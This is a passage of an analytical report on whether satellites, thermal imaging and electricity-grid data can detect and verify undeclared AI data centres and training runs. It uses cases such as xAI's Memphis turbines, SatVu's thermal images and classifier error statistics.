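The photographs show how many turbines xAI had, but only permit records can show how many were unauthorised, and accounts of the permits differ. The Federation of American Scientists writes that xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation that threatened to sue the company, maintains that xAI installed the turbines without any permits. *Elon Musk’s xAI powering its facility in Memphis with ‘illegal’ generators*, a press report reposted on e-mc2.gr, quotes a local campaigner who said that xAI had applied for 15 turbines but held no permit.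 Depending on the account, either 20 or all 35 of the turbines were unauthorised.

After complaints, xAI began dismantling the extra turbines. By July 2025 it had approval for 15 permanent ones, and the satellite image from October shows 12. The study concludes that xAI was staying within that limit.

That conclusion applies to only one site. Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* reports that by late January 2026 xAI had 27 unpermitted turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a nearby data centre. An observer who counted turbines only in Memphis would have missed them. If an agreement limits a company or a country, monitors need to know about all of its sites.

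The October image suggests that analysts could have counted the original 35 turbines by satellite, but the discovery came from an aircraft. A campaign group can arrange such a flight in the United States, but a government under suspicion can close its airspace to foreign aircraft.

### Whether a finished site is running

Days after the photographs came out, the mayor of Memphis said that only 15 of the 35 turbines were running. Ordinary photographs are little help in checking this, because an idle turbine looks much like a running one. The Southern Environmental Law Center arranged another flight with a thermal camera, and the images showed more than 30 turbines running, according to its *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*.

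Thermal images taken by drone in January 2026 showed at least 15 turbines running in Southaven, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026). The US Environmental Protection Agency had stated nearly two weeks earlier that such turbines required permits.

Gas turbines are easy to detect with a thermal camera because their exhaust is several hundred degrees Celsius. A data centre's cooling equipment is much less hot, but it can still show whether a finished building is in use. One example is the data centre that Nebius is building in Vineland, New Jersey, with six planned units of 50 MW each. Industry data listed the first unit as operational since October 2025 and the second since February 2026.

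SynMax, a company that sells monitoring of energy projects, flew a thermal drone over the site on 9 March 2026. Its *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) reports that the second unit was still a steel frame, which an ordinary photograph would also have shown. The first unit looked complete, with cooling equipment installed across the roof, but all of it was cold in the thermal images. SynMax concluded that the building was not yet operating.

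SynMax was advertising its own service and cited no confirmation from Nebius. A single flight also can't show whether a building has never started or is only temporarily off. Still, a cold roof is strong evidence against any claim that a 50 MW building is busy.

Publicly available visible-light images show few signs of whether a facility is operating. The Federation of American Scientists notes that once construction ends, there may be little to see except vehicles, which only suggest that staff are present. Epoch AI found a rare clue in the snow in the fan openings of some Alibaba chillers, which suggested that those units were idle. With a thermal camera, analysts could look for idle units on any clear night.

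### SatVu's image of a bitcoin mine

A foreign government that cannot fly over a site would have to take thermal images from orbit. The best-known public example for a computing site is an image from SatVu (2025), a British company that sells thermal satellite images. It shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 metres. SatVu did not name the owner, but Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Riot Platforms' mine, which uses 700 MW, is in Rockdale.

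SatVu reports distinct heat patterns across the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and says they show which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. That is plausible, because equipment under load warms up. But SatVu hopes to sell such images to investors, and its release omits temperatures, the number of active units and the mine's electricity use. Without a meter reading taken at the same time as the image, nobody outside SatVu can say how accurate its interpretation is.

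SatVu also advertises the image as showing activity "inside" the data centre, but any conclusion about the interior is an inference from the cooling and electrical equipment.

The image was also at least about two years old when SatVu released it on 16 December 2025. SatVu described it as "near-real-time" but did not give the date it was taken. According to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, it came from the company's first satellite, HotSat-1, before the satellite's camera failed. The European Space Agency's *About HotSat-1* records that the satellite went into orbit in June 2023 and worked until December of that year. The image is evidence of how much detail the camera could resolve, but not of how quickly SatVu could report that a data centre had started up.

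### HotSat-2

SatVu had no satellite of its own in orbit for more than two years after that failure. SatVu (2026) announced the launch of HotSat-2 on 30 March 2026, on a SpaceX rocket from California. Commercial operations began at the end of June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). The World Meteorological Organization's satellite database entry *HOTSAT-2*, last updated on 1 July 2026, lists the satellite as operational at an altitude of 512 kilometres.

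The first images came out in May and showed energy plants rather than data centres. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) describes activity at a Cuban refinery on 25 April, two days before the government announced its first refined products from domestic crude. That announcement fits the image and gives the example some outside support. SatVu also describes a gas plant in Australia as running at half its capacity, but doesn't explain how it arrived at that figure.

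HotSat-2 passes over most places at around noon and midnight. At noon the sun heats roofs and roads, which can mask the warmth of equipment. Night images are usually easier to interpret, but some surfaces stay warm after dark. SatNow's *SatVu Begins Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Imaging Satellite* describes a HotSat-2 image in which the roads of Riyadh give off stored heat at night. A single warm roof is therefore weak evidence, and an analyst would want to compare it with similar buildings nearby and with earlier images of the same roof.

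A satellite can also miss changes between passes. The NATO Innovation Fund (2026), which backs SatVu, argues for a larger fleet because one satellite can observe any point on Earth but cannot return to it as often as several can. SatVu plans eight satellites and hopes eventually to offer 20 passes a day.

Cloud blocks thermal infrared, so an operator in a persistently overcast region could start up a data centre weeks before a thermal satellite got a clear view. SatVu nevertheless advertised continuous monitoring "regardless of weather" in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), which it published when it had no working satellite.

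Governments may have better thermal sensors than SatVu. According to The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026), the United States probably has powerful ones but shares their images only within the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Commercial images are less secret, so a government could show them to other parties when making an accusation.

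### Detail and coverage

At a resolution of 3.5 metres, HotSat-2 can separate the main parts of a data centre but not every piece of equipment. A 5.5-metre fan at Google's Omaha site would be less than two pixels across. A chiller the size of a 12-metre shipping container would be three or four pixels long and less than one pixel wide, so several side by side could merge into one warm patch.

Thermal satellites that cover more ground record less detail. One SatVu scene covers a square 4 kilometres on a side. Hydrosat (2026), another thermal imaging company, plans satellites that will photograph strips up to 340 kilometres wide at 25 metres per pixel, with the first two launches due in 2027. The 100,000-square-metre Ajman site would fill about 160 of those pixels, but only ten in images from NASA's Landsat satellites, whose thermal pixels are 100 metres wide. An analyst might still recognise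 from those images that a large building was warm, but not which of its chillers were working. The coarser satellites are better suited to watching many places at once, and HotSat-2 to examining a site already picked out.

### From heat to load

Nearly all of a data centre's electricity becomes heat, but a thermal camera measures only the infrared radiation from surfaces, which is a small part of the total. This makes it difficult to read the data centre's power directly from a thermal image.

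If every surface on the Ajman site were at 27 °C and the surrounding ground were at 17 °C, each square metre of the site would radiate nearly 60 watts more than a square metre of that ground. Over 100,000 square metres, the extra radiation would total less than 6 MW, compared with the site's planned capacity of 100 MW. Moving air and water vapour would carry away most of the remaining heat, and a thermal camera detects little of either.

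Surface temperature also depends on the wind, the weather and the cooling system. Evaporative cooling towers can remove the same amount of heat as air-cooled equipment at lower temperatures, so a site that looks cooler may be using just as much power. To estimate power use from temperatures alone, an analyst would need to model all of these factors, preferably with readings from similar sites whose load was known.

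Counting the active equipment is simpler. If a site has 40 identical chillers and only 30 are warm, its cooling load is probably no more than about three quarters of its capacity. Epoch AI's model can estimate that capacity, but any error in the estimate carries over to the load. Operators also sometimes run all their chillers at partial load instead of running a few hard. All 40 would then be warm at half load, and the count would overstate the power. Several images over weeks or months could show whether more units were coming into use, which is easier to establish than the exact load at one time.

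Independent research gives some support for using thermal images to tell whether a known facility is operating. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes how Stanford faculty and students tested commercial thermal images on nuclear sites and concluded that a previously dormant reactor in North Korea was likely operating. However, they also used optical images and open sources, so their conclusion did not rest on thermal images alone, and a reactor is a different target from a data centre.

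The Federation of American Scientists treats thermal and radar imaging of data centres as subjects for future research. Radar could track construction through cloud, but it would not have shown whether the chillers in Vineland were running, because a chiller reflects microwaves the same way whether it is on or off.

### AI or bitcoin

Even a perfect measurement of heat would not show what the computers were doing. Bitcoin mining, for example, uses chips specialised for guessing the answer to a numerical puzzle. These chips can't train an AI model, but they turn electricity into heat just as AI chips do.

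The Rockdale mine shows how large the resulting mistake could be. Its 700 MW, if the mine is Riot's, is more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of the IT power at Ulanqab. If an observer found a similar site in a closed country, took all 700 MW for IT power and assumed that it held the same chips as Stargate Abilene, they would estimate its capacity at more than 800,000 H100-equivalents, though its real capacity for AI might be zero.

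Visible equipment might help to distinguish a cryptocurrency mine from an AI facility. A mine can shut down during a power cut and lose only the income from those hours, so its owner has little reason to buy many backup generators. Their absence would suggest mining, but only weakly, because the largest AI sites are also installing fewer generators relative to their power.

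## Searching satellite images for data centres nobody has reported

At Ajman and Memphis, the analyst knew the location before looking at any images. An observer searching for a hidden data centre would have to search images of a whole country without knowing where to look. 404 Media reports that Epoch AI's staff expect some sites to be so obscure that no news, rumour or database mentions them. They mainly mean small sites, but a large one that a government kept secret would also be missing from these sources. To find it from images alone, analysts would have to distinguish it from all the other large buildings in the country. There would be too many to examine by eye, so software would have to do most of the sorting.

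### Clymer's classifier

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories. Developers usually train it on pictures that people have labelled, then test it on labelled pictures it was not trained on. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, released a data-centre classifier on GitHub. Koopmanschap and Barten report its results, which are the basis for their claim that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW.

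The classifier recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 MW but missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the 0.5 MW sites was a university cluster.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how the classifier works, how many sites Clymer tested it on, or what share of other buildings it wrongly labels as data centres (its false-positive rate).

A perfect score is hard to interpret without knowing how many sites were tested. A classifier that misses one large data centre in ten would still have about a 35% chance of recognising all of them in a sample of ten. If a classifier recognises all *n* sites in a test, the highest plausible miss rate *m*, at 95% confidence, satisfies (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

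| Large sites tested, all recognised | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |

A sample of 300 would be hard to assemble. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Pilz and Heim's 2023 estimate that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. They add that this is probably an undercount, and companies have built many more since. But someone developing a detector needs some of them for training and different ones for testing.

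The four misses are weak evidence too, because a classifier that recognised half of all small data centres would still miss all four about once in 16 tries. The sample has no data centres between 3.2 MW and 10 MW, so the size at which the classifier begins to fail could be anywhere in that range, or somewhat above it. The 10 MW figure is a convenient round number, not a limit that Clymer measured.

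Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis, but they argue that one is enough to show that detection is possible at that scale. The analysis shows only that software can recognise some large data centres in pictures of them. The sites' capacities were already known, so the sites were probably not secret. Without a false-positive rate, the result also can't show that the software would be useful in a search, because a program that labelled every large building as a data centre would get the same perfect score above 10 MW.

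### Cooling equipment at four sizes

Koopmanschap and Barten also make an argument that does not depend on the classifier. They consider sites with the equivalent of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100s, at about one kilowatt per H100. For the three smaller sizes, they work out what cooling equipment the site would need and use a 2018 government survey to find how common that equipment is on ordinary American commercial buildings.

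A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat. It would need an array of cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant, which is economic only above 5 to 10 MW. Towers at this scale stand on the ground in tall groups and look different from the small units on some office roofs. The site could fit in about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. Few buildings of that size have any cooling tower, so an array beside one would be conspicuous.

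Manufacturers' standard designs for a site of 1,000 H100-equivalents use air-cooled chillers and no cooling towers. The chillers are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad, the same as those at hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices. A site of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its outdoor condensers are the same shape and size as those of an ordinary air conditioner.

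| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | US commercial buildings with similar equipment | Detection if nobody hides the site | Detection if somebody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Not described | Not given | Mostly reliable | Likely, but not certain |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling-tower array or large water-cooled chiller plant | Any cooling tower: 3% of buildings up to 18,500 m², 43% of larger ones | Mostly reliable | Uncertain |
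| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers: 3% of buildings, 19% of floor space | Much harder | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units | Packaged units: 43% of buildings, 58% of floor space | Infeasible | Infeasible |

The last two columns summarise Koopmanschap and Barten's judgements, which they based on reasoning about equipment rather than a trial. They call active concealment "under-investigated" and conclude only that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the largest would be difficult to hide. They do not discuss cooling for a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, but one of Google's 79 MW buildings in Omaha has seven large cooling towers, which gives an idea of the scale.

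The percentages support the argument less than they seem to. About 3% of smaller buildings have a cooling tower and about 3% of all buildings have central chillers, yet Koopmanschap and Barten treat the towers as anomalous and the chillers as unremarkable. The 10 MW site stands out because it has so much cooling for its size. Ten megawatts in 2,000 square metres is 5,000 watts per square metre, whereas an office needs about 100. An analyst could look for the same mismatch at 1 MW, so detection may not decline as sharply below 10 MW as Koopmanschap and Barten suggest.

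That clue works only when the building is small. Nearly half of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. The survey also leaves out factories, many of which have cooling towers. In an industrial district, even a large array of towers might not attract attention.

Newer chips will also change the sizes in the table. At the ratio of computing capacity to power that Epoch AI projects for Omaha in late 2028, a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only 4.4 MW of IT power and could use the less conspicuous equipment of a smaller class.

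### The dispute over searching from scratch

The Federation of American Scientists is much less optimistic, and doubts that analysts can find even sites of 50 to 100 MW without prior information about their location. Its guide calls automated detection "primarily conceptual at present" because a developer would need many training images and an accurate model, and would still have trouble telling data centres from other industrial sites.

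Taken literally, the remark about automation was out of date, since Clymer had released his classifier the year before the guide appeared. But a search program must reject warehouses and factories as well as recognise data centres, and the doubts raised in the guide about whether it can reject them remain unanswered.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides focus on different errors, and both could be right about the same detection program. Koopmanschap and Barten call detection reliable because the classifier missed no large data centre. The Federation of American Scientists worries that data centres look so much like other buildings that an analyst would flag many of those too.

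They also differ on how much data centres have in common. Koopmanschap and Barten treat cooling equipment as the key feature. The Federation of American Scientists drew its list of features mostly from American sites and warns that these are guidelines rather than strict rules. Amazon's enormous site in New Carlisle, Indiana, supports the warning because it has no outdoor cooling equipment to identify it by.

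Scher and Thiergart take a position between the two. They rate visual satellite monitoring as highly feasible within a year, but caution that data centres may be hard to tell apart from other industrial buildings. They suggest that cooling may distinguish data centres from these buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes a more modest use of satellite images, to help choose suspect sites for inspectors to visit. It expects that data centres that are underwater or otherwise well hidden would still be hard to identify from images and open sources.

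None of these works reports a blind search. Researchers could run one cheaply in a country with good public records. Analysts would receive images of a whole region without any names or addresses and list every data centre above 10 MW. Someone else would compare the list with the records and count the sites the analysts missed and the buildings they wrongly included. Until someone runs such a test, the Federation of American Scientists' caution remains the better guide to searching a country.

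### One hidden site among 100,000 buildings

A worked example shows why false positives matter so much. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings that are large enough to be candidates, and exactly one is a hidden AI data centre. A program examines a picture of each. Its sensitivity, meaning the share of real targets that it flags, is 95%, and its false-positive rate is 1%. The results are:

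- Chance that the program flags the hidden site = 95%
- False alarms = 99,999 × 1% ≈ 1,000
- Chance that a flagged building is the hidden site = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1%

The program is useful because it cuts the number of buildings analysts have to examine from 100,000 to 1,000. But 999 of those 1,000 are false alarms, so a government could hardly accuse another of hiding a data centre, or demand an inspection, on this evidence.

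Better sensitivity would barely help. Even if the program never missed a target, the chance that a flagged building was the hidden site would still be about 0.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would leave only ten false alarms, but to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, a developer would have to run the program on about 30,000 ordinary buildings without a false alarm. A program that wrongly flags none of 100 warehouses could still have a false-positive rate of 3%, by the same calculation as for missed sites, which would mean 3,000 false alarms in this country.

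Analysts can instead apply more tests to the buildings that the first test flags. They could first look for cooling equipment in an ordinary photograph, then for a warm roof or warm chillers in a thermal image. As a third test, they could compare thermal images from different times of day. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data centre may stay within a narrow range of temperatures around the clock, because its chips run and need cooling constantly. This example assumes that each test has the same 95% sensitivity and 1% false-positive rate.

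If the tests are independent, a building that wrongly triggers one is no more likely than any other to trigger the next. Each test then removes 99% of the remaining false alarms. The second test leaves ten, and the third leaves an average of 0.1. A building that all three flag has about a 90% chance of being the hidden site. Requiring all three flags also raises the risk of missing the site, since the chance that it triggers every test is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 86%.

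### Lawful data centres and bitcoin mines

The tests would not be independent in practice. A lawful data centre has chillers, gives off heat and runs day and night, so it would trigger all three tests for the same reasons as a hidden one, and so would many bitcoin mines. SatVu's thermal image of the Texas mine shows cooling systems and substations much like those of a data centre.

Suppose 500 of the 1,000 false alarms from the first test are lawful data centres and bitcoin mines, and each later test flags 95% of them, the same share as for hidden sites. The other 500 are ordinary buildings, and each later test flags 1% of those.

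| Tests that flag the building | Chance that the hidden site is still on the list | False alarms, independent tests | False alarms, with 500 lookalikes | Chance that a listed building is the hidden site, with lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| First and second | 90% | 10 | 480 | 0.2% |
| All three | 86% | 0.1 | 451 | 0.2% |

The second test removes nearly all the ordinary buildings but almost none of the lookalikes. The third is nearly useless, because it leaves the odds unchanged and increases the risk of missing the real target. With only 100 lookalikes, the result would be better but still poor, with about 90 false alarms left after three tests.

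The figure of 500 is invented, but a large country could plausibly have that many. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The average is 75 MW, well above the size at which they expect satellite detection to work.

Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless describe satellite images and electricity records as independent. They reason that a data centre that looks like an ordinary building may still draw an unusual amount of power, and vice versa. That is a good reason to use both methods, but the benefit depends on analysts following up every building that either one flags. If the methods were independent and each had the error rates in the example, this would raise the chance of catching the hidden site to 99.75% and double the false alarms to about 2,000. Requiring both methods to agree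 would shorten the list, but it would miss any site that either method missed.

The two methods are also only partly independent. Checking electricity use would rule out a hotel with large chillers, and checking images would rule out an aluminium smelter that draws steady power but has no chillers. However, a computing site's cooling equipment removes the heat that its electricity use produces, so both methods detect signs of the same power use, and a bitcoin mine would look suspicious on either.

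An observer could shorten the list by crossing off the lawful sites. If public records, company announcements or declarations accounted for 490 of the 500 lookalikes, only about ten would remain. But a secretive state may not provide those records, and the observer would still miss a forbidden project run inside a declared site. To tell the hidden site from the remaining ten, the observer would need evidence on which they differ, such as who bought the chips or what an employee reports, rather than more images of heat and cooling equipment.

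### Automated searches for other industrial sites

Researchers have automated the search for several other kinds of structure. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) presents a worldwide dataset of solar and wind energy over time, derived from satellite images. *Spatio-Temporal Detection of Photovoltaic Systems on Industrial Building Rooftops Using Satellite Imagery* (2026) uses machine learning to find solar panels on industrial roofs. This resembles finding chillers on a data hall, since both involve identifying equipment on top of a large, plain building. The study cites a national map of China's ground-mounted solar power stations at ten-metre resolution, the same as the free images from Sentinel-2. An automated survey of a whole country is therefore practical for at least one kind of large industrial site.

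Solar farms are easier to find than data centres. A program can detect solar panels directly, but a data centre's computers are under a roof, so the program must infer their presence from equipment that other buildings also have. A map of 10,000 solar farms is also still useful if 1% of its entries are wrong, whereas the same number of errors, 100 false alarms, would be a much bigger problem in a search for one hidden data centre.

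A building's surroundings also affect how easily it can be detected. Spanier, Hoeser and Kuenzer (2025), in *Deep learning-based object detection of offshore platforms on Sentinel-1 Imagery*, used radar images to detect platforms at sea, where a metal structure stands out against open water. A data hall in an industrial park, by contrast, is surrounded by other large metal roofs. They also examined how synthetic training data affects detection. Because there are so few large data centres to learn from, a developer of a program to find them might also want to add artificial examples. These would help only if they resembled the sites the program had to find, and nobody knows what a deliberately hidden data centre looks like.

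Nuclear facilities are a closer parallel, since they are rare and governments sometimes hide them. *Satellite Imagery Analysis for Critical Infrastructure* (Elliott, Shields et al., 2022) describes work at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, on detecting them with convolutional neural networks, a common type of image-recognition program. The researchers studied "explainable" networks, which help an analyst find out which parts of an image led to the result. In a search for data centres, this would help an analyst notice, for example, if a program trained on American sites had learned to recognise open-air substations. Such a program would do badly in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, where substations may be indoors.

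Automated image analysis can also be deceived, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) cites research on attacks against object-detection software.

### Fewer candidates

A government could also reduce false alarms by testing fewer buildings. Even free satellite images can reveal the construction of a large building, so the government could test only recent ones. If only 5,000 of the 100,000 candidates in the example were built in the past four years, a program with a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 50 false alarms rather than 1,000.

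This would require software that compares images over time. Goldberg, Ratto and colleagues say in *Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity* that detecting an activity is inherently more complex than detecting an object, partly because someone must first define the activity's bounds. Construction is easier to define than most activities because it leaves a building behind, but the software would still have to distinguish a new data hall from a new warehouse.

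A government could afford the images. According to the Federation of American Scientists, commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. If each candidate site took one square kilometre, images of all 100,000 would cost $1.5 million at the lowest price, or $30 million at $300 per square kilometre. Covering all of China once, about 9.6 million square kilometres, would cost at least $144 million. A government could save most of that by using free images to choose candidates and buying sharp images only of those. Its own satellites might already have photographed many of them.

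A search limited to new buildings would miss any data centre set up in an older building. The Federation of American Scientists notes that smaller data centres are sometimes in existing corporate or industrial buildings, where they may lack the features that distinguish large sites. Such a search would therefore work best for the largest new campuses, and analysts would need other leads to find computers in older buildings.

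## Electric load and intercepted signals

A data centre in an old factory may have nothing on its roof to identify it, but it still needs electricity. Its meter readings would show how much power it was using, and more frequent measurements might show that it was training a model. In a closed country, however, the meter belongs to the state being monitored or to a company that answers to that state. Intercepted communications could reveal more about the site's purpose, though there is little public evidence of how well that works.

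### A load that hardly varies

Most commercial buildings use much more electricity by day than by night. A large computing site can run around the clock, so its load stays high and nearly flat. Koopmanschap and Barten consider searching utility records for this pattern, but they find many other customers with similar loads.

| H100-equivalents | Load | Other customers with a steady load of similar size |
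|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Bitcoin mines, metal smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Medium-sized businesses with refrigeration, telecoms equipment or night shifts |

The United States has millions of customers in the last group. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, also counts hydrogen plants and arc furnaces among large loads. Arc furnaces melt steel in batches, so they are easier to rule out. A data centre that answers users' questions may be harder to recognise than one that trains models, because its load rises at busy times of day.

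A meter reading shows how much power a site is actually using, unlike a count of chillers. Wasil and colleagues suggest using a site's energy use to estimate how many arithmetic operations it performed, but they caution that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. The estimate also depends on the type of chip, as do estimates from cooling equipment.

### Power swings during training

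Training can add a regular fluctuation to this steady load. Developers divide the work among thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, and repeat the same steps many times:

- Each GPU performs calculations on its own share of the data, using close to its maximum rated power.
- The GPUs exchange and combine their results, and their power can fall almost to the idle level.
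- Once every GPU has the combined result, they all start calculating again.

Because the GPUs work in step, the power use of the whole site can rise and fall with them. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, gives measurements from a large training job on H100 servers. The fluctuations were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or from one cycle every five seconds to three cycles a second. In general, the paper reports, a GPU's power may drop at least once a second or only once every tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job.

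The evidence for how much a whole site's power swings is less direct. Choukse and colleagues write that a single data centre's power can swing by tens of megawatts, but they cite a case study of Colossus by one of its suppliers rather than their own measurements. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) also relies on earlier work. It gives swings of tens to hundreds of megawatts for the largest sites, with changes faster than 10 MW per second.

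Grid operators have seen computing loads oscillate. Slides in the CIGRE US National Committee's *NGN Webinar May 21 2025* (2025) list one such event in Texas and another at Dominion, a utility that serves Virginia.

The size of a power swing is a poor guide to the size of a site. If 16 training jobs each swing by 5 MW at unrelated times, the swings partly cancel. The combined swing grows with the square root of the number of jobs, so it would typically be about 20 MW, compared with 80 MW if all 16 jobs swung at the same time.

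A regular swing in electric load would be one of the few physical signs of what a facility's computers are doing. The machines in a bitcoin mine work independently, so nothing should make them pause together every few seconds. A swing that continued for weeks at a known data centre would therefore be good evidence of training, though it would not identify the model or its owner.

### Detecting the swings

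Ordinary load records are too coarse to show these swings. Utilities typically compare planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, according to Choukse and colleagues. A 15-minute average covers 900 one-second cycles, so a training site would look steady.

Grid operators have faster sensors called phasor measurement units, which record voltage and current many times a second. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026) found that they work well for slow oscillations but can understate fast ones because they filter the signal. Most of the fluctuations in the H100 measurements are probably slow enough for these sensors to record.

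Sensors away from the data centre can pick up changes in the grid. *Measurement-Based Assessment of Decadal Inertia and Primary Frequency Response Trends* (2026) uses data from a network of sensors across North America, connected to the low-voltage lines that supply ordinary buildings. The sensors record how the grid's frequency responds when a power station fails, but the paper takes the size of each failure in megawatts from NERC's records. A foreign state could presumably put such a sensor in its embassy, though no public source documents this.

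Locating the source of an oscillation is harder than detecting it. Engineers have developed several methods for locating the source after a disturbance, according to *Grid-Aware Assessment of Forced Oscillations from Spatially Distributed Large Loads* (2026). Grid operators can use measurements from many places and a detailed model of the network, but a foreign state with a few sensors might detect an oscillation without knowing which city it came from.

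Grid faults can also reveal computing loads. On 10 July 2024 a failed component on a power line in the eastern United States caused six brief voltage dips within 82 seconds. Customers' own equipment disconnected about 1.5 gigawatts of demand, all of which NERC determined was data-centre-type load, according to Power Magazine. An observer who measured such a drop might learn roughly how much computing a region had. But Bitcoin mines in Texas have also disconnected suddenly, so the observer could not tell from the drop whether the load was mining or AI.

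The swings may become less useful as evidence because operators have good reasons to suppress them. Choukse and colleagues studied them because they can damage generators, and they tested or simulated three remedies:

- software that runs extra calculations when a GPU would otherwise be idle
- a setting on newer Nvidia chips that keeps power above a minimum
- batteries in the server racks

In a simulation using the H100 measurements, keeping each GPU at or above 90% of its rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. Even at that setting, each GPU's power can vary by at least 20% of its rating, so some utilities may require further smoothing. The Long Island Power Authority, for example, limits the combined size of a site's oscillations between 0.1 and 5 hertz to 20 MW, according to *Comparative Analysis of Large Load Interconnection Requirements Across U.S. Transmission Entities* (2026). If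 other utilities adopt similar limits, observers will learn little from a steady load about whether a site is training a model.

### The US search for bitcoin mines

The 137 American cryptocurrency mines that Koopmanschap and Barten mention come from a list by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). According to EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), agency staff identified them through trade publications, company financial reports, news articles, internet searches and mining companies' replies to members of Congress. The staff did not find the mines by searching for unusual electric loads.

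The 10,275 MW total covers only the 101 mines whose maximum power EIA could establish, so the average is about 102 MW per mine rather than 75 MW. The agency had both a location and a capacity for only 52 mines.

To check the total, EIA compared two estimates of electricity use. If the 101 mines ran at 80% of capacity, they would use about 70 terawatt-hours a year. The other estimate, based on worldwide bitcoin mining and the American share of it, was between 25 and 91 terawatt-hours. The two are consistent, but the range is too wide to show how many mines are missing from the list.

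EIA says the difficulty arises because mines range from single computers to enormous buildings, they are scattered among millions of electricity customers, and their owners can move the machines to wherever power is cheap. Truthout's *Crypto Mining May Use More Electricity Than the Entire State of Washington* adds that private contracts with local utilities often hide how much electricity larger mines use. EIA planned a mandatory survey for 2024 but discontinued it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) cautions that EIA's map of the 52 mines is not a complete inventory.

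A large, steady electric load reveals little about what is using the power. Two of the largest cryptocurrency mines are in Rockdale, Texas, on the site of a former aluminium smelter, and EIA reports that each could require up to 500 MW. An observer who knew only that the site drew hundreds of megawatts around the clock might not notice that computers had replaced the smelter. The site's response to electricity prices could help distinguish mining from AI training, because miners often shut down when electricity becomes expensive, while a company training a model has more reason to keep its costly chips running.

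### Load records in a closed country

EIA was working in its own country and could legally demand information. A foreign government would have to obtain load records from the utility or grid operator, and Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that this could require espionage. Records from a whole region would be more useful than those from one site, because analysts could look for large loads that no known factory or data centre explained.

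Even complete electricity records might not be enough to find every facility. China banned cryptocurrency transactions in 2021 and many miners left, but 21% of major bitcoin mining pools were still there that December, according to an index cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Chinese authorities could presumably get records from their own grid, so they had either failed to find some of the mines or chosen to tolerate them.

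National electricity statistics are easier to obtain but much too coarse to reveal a data centre. Wasil and colleagues note that economists have used energy consumption to question China's reported economic growth, but that method can reveal a discrepancy across a whole economy. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, which would be 0.03% of average demand in a country that uses as much electricity as the United States (about 450,000 MW).

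An observer without records could look for new power lines and substations. A high-voltage line to a place with no known industry would be worth investigating, though it might supply a smelter rather than a data centre.

Power station output can provide another lead. EIA examined five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania where cryptocurrency miners had set up operations. The plants' combined output rose sharply from 2021, and a growing share of it was used on site. But EIA identified the plants from press articles and company reports, and took their output figures from a survey of nearly every American power station. A foreign observer might see from steam or heat that a little-used plant had become busy, without knowing where the electricity was going.

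### Sites that generate their own power

If a data centre generates its own electricity, the utility may have no record of its load, and there may be no new power line to photograph. If the site has no connection to the grid, sensors elsewhere on the grid can't detect its power swings either. Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid generation a relatively straightforward way for a site of any size to defeat power monitoring.

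However, on-site generation also produces visible evidence. Gas turbines need fuel and have hot exhausts, which thermal cameras detected in Memphis. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, so covert generation on that scale may be possible. But a nuclear plant typically turns only about a third of its heat into electricity. To supply 130 MW, it would release about 260 MW of waste heat, and the data centre would release another 130 MW, so the combined site would give off about three times as much heat as the data centre alone.

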